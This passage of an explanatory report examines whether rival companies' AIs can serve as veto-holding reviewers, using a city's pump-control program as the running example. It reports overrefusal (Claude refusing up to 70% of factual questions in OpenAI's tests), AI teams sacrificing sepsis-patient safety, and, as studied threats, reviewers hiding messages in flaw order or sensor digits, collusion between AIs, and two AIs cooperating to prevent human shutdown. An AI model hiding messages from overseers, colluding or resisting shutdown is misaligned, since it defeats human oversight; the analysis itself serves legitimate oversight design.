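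A rule requiring a demonstration would have excluded few of these objections. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a reproduction, either a specific input and its output or a command the reviewer had run and its result. In the 205 rejections of wrong patches, reviewers named the defect that the stricter tests had exposed in 146 cases and part of it in another 23.

In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer named the defect in the comments and accepted the patch anyway. If each of those comments had counted as an objection, the share of wrong patches that got through without one would have fallen from 59% to 36%. Objections to correct patches would probably have increased too, but the study did not analyze the comments on correct patches. This is a good reason to have the reviewer report every failure it can demonstrate and let someone else decide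 whether the failure matters.

Not all of the acceptances were mistakes. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checked. Without those patches, the study no longer shows that high effort catches more than low effort. In the six cases where the request clearly required that behavior, Opus at medium or high effort accepted only one patch. AI models did this classification and the analysis of the comments, and no person validated either.

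Disagreement about what the request required also explains most of the rejections of correct patches. Of 27 such rejections, 24 pointed to a real defect, but in 23 of those 24, the project's official fix had the same defect or the defect lay outside the request. Requiring the reviewer to reproduce the defect would have filtered out few of these rejections. That requirement is more useful against invented flaws, a known problem with CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2024 to criticize code written by ChatGPT.

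Reviewing a hostile designer's work would be a harder test. The agents that wrote these patches weren't trying to hide anything, and the reviewers faced no penalty for missing a flaw. Shen and colleagues cite another study in which an AI judge detected adversarial security patches with an average accuracy of only 55.4%.

Familiarity with the code may have made the reviewers less careful. Opus could reproduce many of Django's official fixes from memory. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches when it could reproduce the whole fix and 27% when it could reproduce only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may have compared the patch with the memorized fix instead of checking it against the request. A new pump program would have no published fix to memorize, but a competitor's AI might be similarly lenient toward code that resembles its own.

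Rival companies have also reviewed each other's AI models, though without a veto. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results in August. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could test how the models behaved without them. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

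The exercise showed that direct competitors can give each other access and publish unwelcome findings. But neither company could keep the other's model off the market, so neither had to decide whether a flaw was serious enough to block a release. With a veto, the city's competitor would have much more to gain from exaggerating a flaw, and the designer's company would have more reason to resist giving it access.

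### Keeping the design secret

The designer's company might also refuse access because a competitor that reads the program can copy it. Cryptographers' *zero-knowledge* proofs could let someone check a secret design without seeing it. Such proofs exist for ordinary computations, but they are difficult to use when the check also requires a person's judgment or a physical experiment.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give the example of a company that wants to convince a business partner that its AI-designed drug works. The partner wants to test the drug in its own laboratory, but a sample would reveal the drug's structure, which is the trade secret. They prove that no general method can solve this problem, even if the partner spends much more computing time than the original check would take. They also rule out a weaker kind of secrecy, in which the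 partner may learn something about the design but not all of it.

To see why, picture a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, where nobody can predict a result without running the test. The company claims that some molecule passes every test. A dishonest company could choose a molecule at random, pretend that it had passed and send the partner exactly the messages an honest company would send. The partner can discover the lie only by testing that molecule, so it must know which molecule the company chose.

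Debate has the same problem. If both debaters know the secret, either can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the same proof applies to what the other debater and the judge learn together. A competitor with full access to the pump program already knows the secret, so the designer's company would have to protect it with contracts and physical security.

Secrecy is possible if whoever answers the questions also signs the answers. In the drug example, a laboratory could test the molecule and digitally sign each result. The company could then prove that it holds signed results meeting the partner's requirements, without showing the partner the molecule or the results. The laboratory would still see the molecule, and the partner would have to trust it to sign only genuine results and to protect its signing key.

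The city could have a laboratory test the pump program in the same way, but the competitor would be much less useful as a reviewer. It could check that the program had passed the agreed tests, but it couldn't read the code and design a new test for a weakness it found. Signed tests suit a molecule with a few well-defined requirements better than a program that might fail in unexpected ways.

For the pumps, it may be more practical to let the competitor's AI read everything on an isolated computer that the city controls. Only the objection would leave the computer. The city would erase the AI's copy afterwards, whereas human engineers can't be relied on to forget a design.

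The objection could still contain hidden messages. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can argue accurately enough to win while using small choices to pass on other information. In their model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and its opponent can win only by challenging one that is wrong by more than a set margin. The debater can shift each report slightly within that margin to reveal a hidden fact, and the amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for small errors that persist over several rounds, which makes this harder but doesn't guarantee that the record contains no hidden information.

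A reviewer's list of flaws could also carry a hidden message. An AI that reported 20 real flaws could encode about 61 bits in their order alone, enough for a short password. The city could prevent this by re-sorting the list. The AI could hide far more in the last digits of recorded sensor readings, including part of the design. Before showing the objection to anyone at the competitor, the city could round the readings and check that the failure still occurs.

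## Combining several veto holders

A city that worries about missed flaws could hire several reviewers instead of one. It would then have to decide how many must object to block a program.

Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each misses 20% of flawed programs and wrongly blocks 10% of sound ones. If any one of them can veto, a flawed program gets through only when all three miss the flaw:

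0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%

But a sound program needs three approvals, so the share of wrongful vetoes is

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1%

If two reviewers must agree on a veto, a flawed program gets through when at least two of them miss the flaw:

0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.104, or 10.4%

The reviewers wrongly block a sound program when at least two of them object to it:

0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.028, or 2.8%

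The two-vote rule misses fewer flaws and wrongly blocks fewer programs than a single reviewer, although the city has to pay for three reviews. Giving each reviewer a veto reduces missed flaws much further but blocks many more sound programs. If one program in twenty is flawed, giving each reviewer a veto is better than the two-vote rule only when a missed flaw does at least 48 times as much harm as a wrongful veto. That might be true of a flaw that could burst a main under a hospital, but not of one that slightly raises the electricity bill.

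### When reviewers miss the same flaws

These figures depend heavily on independence. Suppose instead that the three reviewers judge 40% of programs as if they were one reviewer, because they learned from the same textbooks or use similar AIs, and judge the other 60% independently. Each still misses 20% of flaws. The chance that all three miss one is now

0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.008 = 0.085

This is more than ten times the figure for independent reviewers. The table applies the same calculation to the other rules.

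| Rule | Missed flaws, independent | Missed flaws, shared errors | Wrongful vetoes, independent | Wrongful vetoes, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Any of three can veto | 0.8% | 8.5% | 27.1% | 20.3% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 14.2% | 2.8% | 5.7% |

More reviewers of the same kind would hardly help. With ten reviewers who can each veto, missed flaws fall only from 8.5% to 8.0%, while wrongful vetoes rise from 20% to 43%.

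If the reviewers use AIs that anyone can buy, a hostile designer could also test flaws on the same AIs until one gets past all of them. This would take about 125 attempts on average if the reviewers' errors were independent, but only about 12 if they share errors as in the example. The city should therefore keep the reviewers' exact models and instructions secret.

Software engineers faced this problem long before they had AI reviewers. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson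 ran each version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two failed together, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, more than one programmer overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so physical separation hadn't made their errors independent.

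Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. They also cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

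### How similar the errors of AI models are

AI models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but accurate models shared many errors even across companies.

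*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, with more capable models making more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models judge other models' answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A reviewer whose AI resembles the designer's might therefore be too lenient, even without wanting to help the designer.

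One way to express the loss is to ask how many independent reviewers would provide as much information as the actual panel. If k reviewers have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the effective number is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of φ = 0.391 among nine models from seven families. The nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and by this formula even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The best single model roughly matched or beat the majority vote on all three sets of questions.

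The questions in Kohli's study asked how one sentence relates to another, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings. But the effective number of independent judges was also about two in a separate test where models chose the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten other judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors.

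So should the city at least insist on AIs from different families? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve less than it seems to. If two reviewers miss flaws at rates p₁ and p₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss a flaw is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If each reviewer misses 20% of flaws and ρ = 0.36, 9.8% of flaws get past both reviewers. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but reducing each reviewer's miss rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. Choosing more accurate reviewers can therefore reduce missed flaws more than choosing reviewers who differ more from each other.

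Gorbett and colleagues found much the same pattern in 15 models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to detect whether a model treated a claim as true, based on its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the share didn't fall.

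Asking AI reviewers a question and its opposite can expose some shared errors, even when no one knows the right answers. The city could ask two reviewers whether the program always keeps the pressure above 20 meters, and then ask separately whether it ever lets the pressure drop to 20 meters or below. Only one answer can be yes, so if both reviewers say yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. In tests, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of their shared errors, depending on the dataset. It can't expose a shared error when each reviewer's two answers are consistent with each other but wrong.

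These studies used short questions with fixed answers, and most of the models they tested are older than today's best. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so fewer flaws may get past all of them, even if their remaining mistakes are more alike. For the pumps, using different review methods would probably make the reviewers more independent than using different brands of AI. One reviewer could read the code, another could run the simulator without seeing the code, and a third could be an engineer who knows the old pipes. The city can then plant known flaws and count how many all three miss.

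### When reviewers protect against different harms

Several reviewers can also provide coverage that no single one can. A competitor would lose from a program that makes its pumps look faulty, and an insurer would lose from burst mains. A tenants' association would object if pressure dropped in the poor district. In the earlier notation, coverage holds if the residents' gain is a weighted sum of everyone's gains:

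P = αD + β₁R₁ + β₂R₂ + β₃R₃, with all the weights positive

If the designer gains from a program that harms the residents, at least one reviewer must lose from it.

This argument works only if each reviewer can veto alone. Under the two-vote rule, the competitor and the insurer could outvote the tenants' association. A voting rule suits reviewers who look for the same flaws and sometimes make mistakes. Reviewers who guard against different harms each need their own veto, preferably limited to their own subject. The city could combine the two approaches by having three engineers look for burst risks under the two-vote rule while the tenants' association keeps a separate veto over low pressure.

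Separate vetoes also make change harder. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed this point in *Veto Players* (2002), which compares political systems by who must agree to a policy change. Every veto player must accept a new policy, so adding another player can shrink the set of possible changes but never enlarge it.

In the pump-pressure model, the old controller provides 0 extra meters, the residents and the first reviewer want 3, and the designer wants 10. The first reviewer accepts anything from 0 to 6, so the designer proposes 6, which is 3 meters above the residents' ideal. If there is also a second reviewer that wants 2 and accepts anything from 0 to 4, the designer can propose at most 4, which is 1 meter above the residents' ideal.

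A third reviewer that wants a 2.5-meter increase in pressure would accept any increase from 0 to 5 meters. Adding it would change nothing, because the second reviewer is already stricter. But if the third reviewer wants 1 meter less pressure than today, it accepts only changes between −2 and 0 meters. No increase can then satisfy all three, so the old controller stays until a reviewer relents or the city uses a tie-breaking rule. The distance between the reviewers' goals can therefore matter more than the number of reviewers.

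Tsebelis's argument is about what the players want, while the earlier arithmetic is about their mistakes. Three reviewers with identical goals and perfect judgment would block no more programs than one reviewer would. If they sometimes object by mistake, each additional veto also blocks some sound programs.

### When divided power restrains officials

Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997), in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, study when dividing power protects voters from officials who want to enrich themselves. They argue that elections help but aren't enough, and that checks and balances work by giving the executive and the legislature conflicting interests while requiring both to agree on policy.

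Dividing power among officials without requiring them to agree can make things worse. Persson and colleagues warn in a related paper, *Separation of powers and accountability* (1997), that it may create a *common-pool problem*, in which each official draws on the same public money but bears only part of the blame. Suppose a water service needs $10 million a year, and two officials can each add $1 million to customers' bills for a pet project. Each official gets the full benefit of their own project but shares the customers' anger with the other, so both may add the charge, and customers would then pay $12 million.

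Suppose one official sets the total, the other decides how to spend it, and both must sign the budget. The first has little reason to raise the total above $10 million, because the second would choose where the extra money went. The first official does better by keeping bills low and staying in office. Control of the pumps could be divided the same way, with one company's AI setting a limit on total energy use and another's deciding how to distribute the pumping among districts.

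The requirement that parties with conflicting interests agree carries over easily to AI reviewers, because the city can write it into a contract. Other assumptions are less secure:

- **Punishment.** Officials want to keep their jobs. A company similarly wants future contracts, but an AI model may not treat replacement as a loss. The city should probably rely on the company's incentives.
- **Visible results.** Voters can punish waste only if they eventually notice it. Residents may never connect years of weak pressure to one version of a program.
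- **Stable goals.** Tsebelis's analysis takes the players' preferences as given. An AI reviewer's verdict may change with its instructions or after retraining.
- **Separate interests.** Two institutions can have rival ambitions even if their members think alike. Two copies of one model may have neither separate interests nor independent errors.

Both theories also need the veto holders not to coordinate at the public's expense, which is harder to ensure when AIs can communicate cheaply.

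### Proposals to divide power among AIs

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes having isolated AIs check one another without human review. Each AI is far more capable than any person and sits in a "box" from which it can't talk to people or directly to other AIs. It can submit an argument that it is safe and judge the arguments of others, but it can't see their judgments. The protocol treats the largest group of AIs that usually agree with one another as the source of truth. An AI can leave its box once it has a good record and several other AIs with good records accept its argument.

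The idea is like a teacher checking the story of students who say they missed an exam because of a flat tire. The teacher asks each student separately which tire was flat. Students who are telling the truth will give the same answer, while liars who haven't agreed on one probably won't.

Negozio proves that the method identifies the honest AIs with a probability that approaches 1 as the AIs judge more cases. For example, with ten AIs and honest ones that err 10% of the time, just over 200 cases are enough for 99% confidence. But the proof assumes that honest AIs make independent errors and that any pair with a dishonest member agrees on each case with a probability of exactly one half.

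The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which is easy to violate. A dishonest AI could judge honestly in 95% of cases and lie in the 5% that matter to it. It would then agree with an honest AI 79% of the time, compared with 82% for two honest AIs. The agreement threshold in this example has to be between 65% and 67%, so the dishonest AI would easily qualify for the trusted group. Two AIs that approved every argument would also always agree, without communicating. The measurements by Kim and colleagues cast doubt on the first assumption too, since AI models often make the same mistakes without coordinating. Negozio leaves open how to make the AIs different enough and how to build boxes they cannot escape.

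Other proposals are modelled on the three branches of government. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) objects to systems in which one AI plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. Ruan would give these jobs to separate parties and require an independent check before the system releases a result or does anything irreversible. For the pumps, one AI might write the specification and another the program, while a third could block installation. Ruan illustrates the design with an imagined international financial settlement, which shows how the parts would fit together but doesn't test whether the checker would find a flaw.

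In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), AIs write the rules as *smart contracts*, programs that run on a public blockchain. Ordinary software carries out the work under those contracts, and people settle disputes and answer for the AIs they own. The AIs can't change the most basic contracts. The paper announces an experiment in which 50 to 1,000 AIs share a limited pool of resources, to test its main claim that a society of AIs will behave well if each AI is accountable to its owner and most owners are reasonable.

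A public record like this would help the city trace which program controlled which pump and who was responsible for it. But as Ruan and Zhang acknowledge, it doesn't show what happens inside each piece of software, which is where a flaw in the pump program would be. People would also have to judge disputes about programs they can't fully check. Residents who own none of the AIs would depend on those who do to protect them.

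### When each reviewer leaves the problem to another

AIs that behave well alone may behave worse in a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one acting as manager and eight as programmers. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the researchers had made it impossible to do both.

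The teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. A model's results on one task therefore didn't predict how well a team of its copies would behave on the other.

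Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm once they noticed it. These three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on this task, but much less of the gap on the news task.

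Srinivasan and colleagues also tried several remedies:

| Change to the team | Result |
|---|---|
| A reviewer must approve each programmer's part | Did not reliably help, even when told to consider the safety of the whole system |
| All members share a group chat | Partly helped some models on the sepsis task |
| The manager writes a safety document for everyone | Helped modestly and inconsistently |
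| One programmer becomes safety lead and may change any file | Helped more, but not with every model |
| Safety document and safety lead together | Most reliable, though one model still had an 8-point gap on the news task |

The first remedy is especially relevant because it gave each reviewer a veto over one part of the program. Making one agent responsible for the whole program, with the power to fix it, helped more. The document seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious in general.

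All the agents in the study were Claude models working toward shared goals. A rival company has its own reasons to look for flaws, so several rivals might not neglect the task in the same way. But each company would probably use a team of AIs for its review, and the problem could arise within that team. The city could require every reviewing company to put one AI or person in charge of testing the complete program.

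The companies might also make less effort because they rely on one another to catch flaws. If one diligent reviewer would miss 20% of flaws, three independent reviewers who can each veto do worse than that one reviewer once each misses more than about 58%, because 0.585³ is about 0.2. To discourage this reliance, the city could collect sealed reports from all three companies before letting any of them see the others' reports. It could also hold each company that approved a harmful program liable for a fixed share of the damage, instead of dividing one company's share among all three.

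## Preventing deals between designer and reviewer

A competitor that finds a flaw in the pump program can report it to the city or sell its silence to the company that wrote the program. Two companies can compete hard and still both gain from such a deal, because residents bear much of the harm.

### When a deal pays

Suppose the designer's company gains G if the city installs a flawed program, and the competitor loses L. If the competitor proves the flaw instead, it earns a reward R. An open payment might attract an auditor, so the designer's company pays in some roundabout way, such as an overpriced consulting contract, which wastes a share k of the money. The competitor can then receive at most (1 − k)G, and by approving the program it gives up L + R. A deal is possible when

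(1 − k)G > L + R

With G = 100, L = 20, k = 0.5 and no reward, both companies gain from any payment between 40 and 100, of which the competitor receives between 20 and 50. To rule out a deal, the reward must be at least 30.

| Share of the payment wasted | Smallest reward that rules out a deal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80 |
| 25% | 55 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 80% | 0 |

The competitor loses 20 from the flawed program but would still sell its approval, so coverage alone doesn't prevent deals. A reviewer whose interests were exactly opposed to the designer's (L = G) could never gain from a deal, but it would also block every sound program.

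The competitor could also sell a promise not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from a deal to misreport what a supervisor has found. Suppose a search costs the competitor 5 and finds the flaw half the time, so it spends an average of 10 for each flaw it finds. By promising not to look, the competitor also saves this money. If it takes the offer as a sign of a flaw, the reward must be at least 40 to make searching worthwhile.

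### Supervisors who can be bought

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, gives the example of an engineer who checks a sample of a worker's output for faulty pieces. If the employer could see every payment between the engineer and the worker, a fixed salary would be enough to get honest reports, because the engineer would gain nothing by lying. If the engineer and the worker can make hidden payments, they do best to choose whatever report earns them the most together and split the proceeds. The engineer's reports are then worthless if the employer has no other information about quality.

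Tirole expects most hidden deals to involve favors rather than money. Defense contractors, for example, hire officials they have dealt with and accept blame for the government's mistakes. Outsiders who see such favors still have trouble proving a deal, since a contractor can say it hired the official for his talent. The pump companies could similarly defend a generous patent license as ordinary business.

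One defense is to give the supervisor something to lose. Laffont and Tirole (1989), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, study a regulator that can take a firm's side but forfeits its income if consumers prove that it did. Leaving L and R aside, a reviewer that would forfeit a fee F is just deterred if the chance of exposure is

(1 − k)G / [(1 − k)G + F]

In the example, a fee of 50 requires a 50% chance of exposure, and a fee of 150 requires only 25%.

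The outside watchdog also needs a reason to investigate. If an investigation costs a tenants' association 5 and exposing a deal is worth 50 to it, it will investigate only if it expects at least one approval in ten to be corrupt. Some deals will therefore continue, because the association would have no reason to investigate if there were none.

In one version of Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator's decision doesn't affect the price consumers pay, so consumers never investigate and the regulator always colludes. The city should make the program's effects visible to the people who bear them, for instance by publishing the water pressure in each district.

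More hopeful results depend on the parties knowing different things. Che and Kim report that the economists Laffont and Martimort, studying public goods and procurement, found that the principal can prevent collusion at no cost if the agents' private information is uncorrelated. This is little help to the city, because the designer's company and a competent reviewer may both know about the same flaw.

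### Checks that make a reviewer cheaper to buy

Protection against one abuse can increase the risk of another. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2011) makes this argument about presidents. A president without checks can enrich himself and still give poor voters the redistribution they want, so a rich elite has little to offer him. Checks and balances reduce what he can take for himself, so a smaller bribe may be enough to win him over.

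Poor voters who fear the elite's influence may therefore prefer a president with fewer checks. Acemoglu and colleagues use this argument to explain why voters in Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia approved constitutions that strengthened their presidents. They also analyze a survey of 18 Latin American countries. Poorer people were more likely to support a president who closed the legislature if they lived in a country where the elite seemed to have more control over politics. This fits the theory but doesn't show that checks made bribes cheaper.

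The same problem arises if the city bars the competitor from supplying a replacement for a program it vetoes. Suppose that without the ban, a veto would earn the competitor a contract worth 40. Approving a flawed program would then cost it 60, including the lost contract, which is more than the 50 it could receive in a deal. If the city imposes the ban and offers nothing else, approval costs the competitor only 20, and a deal becomes possible. The ban still protects sound programs, but the city should replace the lost profit with a reward that the competitor can earn only by demonstrating a flaw.

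### Deals that nobody has to make

The companies may be able to collude without an agreement. Suppose the city buys a new program every year and the two companies take turns as designer and reviewer. Each could approve the other's flawed programs and expect the same treatment in return. Because no money changes hands, the companies waste none on the arrangement and leave no payment for an auditor to find.

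The first reviewer loses L this year, gains G next year when it is the designer, and so on. Let δ be the value today of a gain of 1 next year, allowing for the chance that the two companies won't meet again. To the first reviewer, the whole arrangement is worth

(δG − L) / (1 − δ²)

If the reviewer reports the flaw instead, it earns R once, and both companies review honestly from then on. The tacit deal holds if keeping it is worth at least R to the reviewer. Without a reward, this requires only δ ≥ L/G, or 0.2 in the example. Most companies are probably patient enough to have a much higher δ.

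| Value today of a gain of 1 next year (δ) | Reward needed to break the deal |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 167 |
| 0.9 | 368 |

A reward of 30, which was just enough to prevent the bribe, breaks the tacit deal only if δ is below about 0.44. The threat to return to honest review is also credible, because each company loses from the other's flaws and would rather block them once the deal is over.

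van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, analyze a similar game for international bodies that decide by consensus. Two members take turns proposing. A proposal that gives the proposer x costs the other member x, and refusing it costs c. With no future to consider, the other member accepts proposals up to c. If refusing would end all further cooperation, it accepts up to c(1 + δ), because it expects to benefit when its own turn comes. With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, the limit rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

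The city can lower this limit by making vetoes cheaper to file. If c were 0.1, the limit would be 0.18. Charging for vetoes would raise the limit, even if it discouraged needless ones.

Such bargains can also be fragile. If members can freely soften their proposals, the threat to stop cooperating after a breakdown isn't credible, because the next proposer would rather offer something modest that the other member will accept. Small favors can continue without the threat. More patience can also weaken the threat. In a version with two sizes of proposal, a symmetric bargain is credible only if the chance of another round is between about 22% and 34%. Above that range, a member gains more by repairing the relationship than by punishing the other.

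Van Elteren and Kleshnina also simulated pairs of simple learning programs. In one setting where another round was very likely, 95% of rounds ended in agreement, but only 0.3% of the pairs had learned rules that neither member could ever gain by breaking. These programs were far simpler than language models, but they show that two parties can fall into a habit of letting each other's proposals through without a stable bargain. The city couldn't tell from a list of approvals whether such a bargain existed.

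### Evidence from pricing experiments

Researchers have studied tacit deals between AIs mostly in simulated markets. Two sellers that keep prices high are much like two reviewers that don't report flaws in each other's designs, since each gives up a short-term gain and relies on the other to do the same.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs came to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on language models also quickly reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless changes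 in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went.

Those models are now old, but later work suggests that collusion depends on the makeup of the market as well as the model. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and when they used different algorithms. In a 2024 study of simpler learning programs, Chica and colleagues penalized any program whose price rose above the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty increased and almost disappeared when the penalty was large.

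That penalty would be hard to copy in the pump review because the city has no equivalent of a market's average price to compare with. It doesn't know how many flaws an honest reviewer would have reported. It would also have trouble telling a deal from errors that the designer and reviewer share unintentionally, a problem that Idowu and colleagues note for AIs with similar training.

None of these pricing agents had a veto over a rival's design. The language models in Ali's bargaining games did, but they had no future favors to protect, so their firmness is weak evidence of how they would behave in yearly reviews.

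### The dispute over very capable AIs

If both parties are AIs much more capable than people, the stakes of a deal may be far higher than in a pump contract. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book behind the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that two such AIs can gain by cooperating against people unless their goals are almost exact opposites. For example, if people may still be able to shut both AIs down, the two could gain by working together to prevent that, even if they want incompatible things.

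| Outcome | First AI | Second AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI takes control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second AI takes control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| People shut down both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the AIs help each other take control from people and then toss a coin to decide which one keeps it, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If people shut both down, each gets 0. The AIs compete over which of them ends up in control, but both would prefer that people lose it.

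If the two AIs had exactly opposite goals, the first would score −1 when the second took control. The coin toss would then be worth 0, the same as a shutdown, so neither AI would gain by helping the other. Yudkowsky thinks current training methods give far too little control over AIs' goals to make them exactly opposite.

An AI that expected its partner to betray it might do better to side with people and help them shut the partner down, especially if it shared some human goals. Those who expect AIs to side with one another reply that another AI would be a more reliable partner than people. Two AIs that reason alike might predict each other's choices, or they might read each other's code to check a promise. People can't check an AI's promises this way, which is why they need a second AI to watch the first. AIs could also negotiate much faster than people could follow.

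Some people who hold this view compare humanity to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other and ends up exploited by both. Critics object that colonial powers often fought each other, and that some native peoples fared much better than others, partly because of the allies they chose.

In the deal condition, promises that AIs can check would bring k close to zero, and the gain G could be control of the world's resources. People may be unable to offer a large enough reward to compete with that. *If Anyone Builds It* compares people to children who rule a city of sociopaths and pay informers from a treasure chest. The payments stop working once the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest.

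A proposed test with two boxed AIs shows how large a reward might have to be. Two teams each build an AI and keep it isolated. Each AI reads the other's code and argues that the other does or doesn't share human values. If people accept that both do, they keep one AI, chosen at random, and mark the other for destruction. The losing AI then gets a last chance to expose the winner. An AI marked for destruction has a 2% chance of release if it has convincingly shown that the other is dangerous.

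The proposal predicts that two misaligned AIs would cooperate, even though the loser seems to have a strong reason to talk. They could agree that the survivor will pursue a mixture of both AIs' goals, and each could check the other's code to confirm that it would keep the agreement. If an even mixture gives each AI half of what it wants, the agreement is worth 25 times as much as a 2% chance of getting everything. To match it, people would have to offer a 50% chance of release, which would defeat the purpose of the test.

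The author suggests erasing all information about the destroyed AI's goals so that the survivor couldn't pursue them. That would be difficult, since the people who built the AI would remember something about it. The author thinks the test is more promising when one of the two AIs shares human values, because that AI would have its own reason to expose the other.

**Eric Drexler**, who writes AI Prospects, questions the assumption that very capable AI must be an agent with lasting goals. People could instead use many specialized systems that each answer a question and then retain nothing. He argues that collusion is difficult if these systems have different training and opposing roles, can communicate little, have little information about the wider situation, and can't make a deal work unless every participant joins. Most of these conditions also have practical advantages. For example, a fixed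 model that keeps no memory of earlier tasks gives more stable results.

Drexler opposes the claim that capable AIs will inevitably collude. A single arrangement in which they don't would refute it, and he doesn't argue that every group of AIs would be safe.

His argument depends heavily on whether the systems decide independently. If each of ten critics has an independent 20% chance of refusing a deal, all ten join it only 11% of the time. With 30 critics, the figure is about 0.1%. But if very capable AIs all reason their way to the same decision, as Yudkowsky expects, 30 critics are no safer than one.

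The AI researcher David Dalrymple takes a position between the two. He finds Drexler's argument convincing for large groups of AIs that people have designed carefully. But he expects the probability of collusion in an unrestricted game between two AIs, such as debate, to approach 1 as the AIs become more capable. He also favors using AI to speed up mathematical search programs that give correct answers even if the AI's suggestions are bad. An AI in that role has very little opportunity to coordinate with others.

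A rival's veto in its simplest form has only two parties, which is too few by Dalrymple's standard. Yudkowsky's table shows that such AIs could have a motive to collude, but not that every arrangement would give them the means. Drexler's conditions would limit the means, but someone would have to put them in place and maintain them against AIs that might be trying to evade them. Nobody has tested either position on AIs that far exceed human abilities, so a city using such AIs would be unwise to rely on one designer and one reviewer.

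### Rewards for reporting

With today's companies and AIs, the city can do much to make side deals harder. Competition authorities often grant immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess, which gives each member a reason to report before the others do. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission, which fined the other members €2.93 billion. The city could similarly let the first pump company to report a deal keep its contracts.

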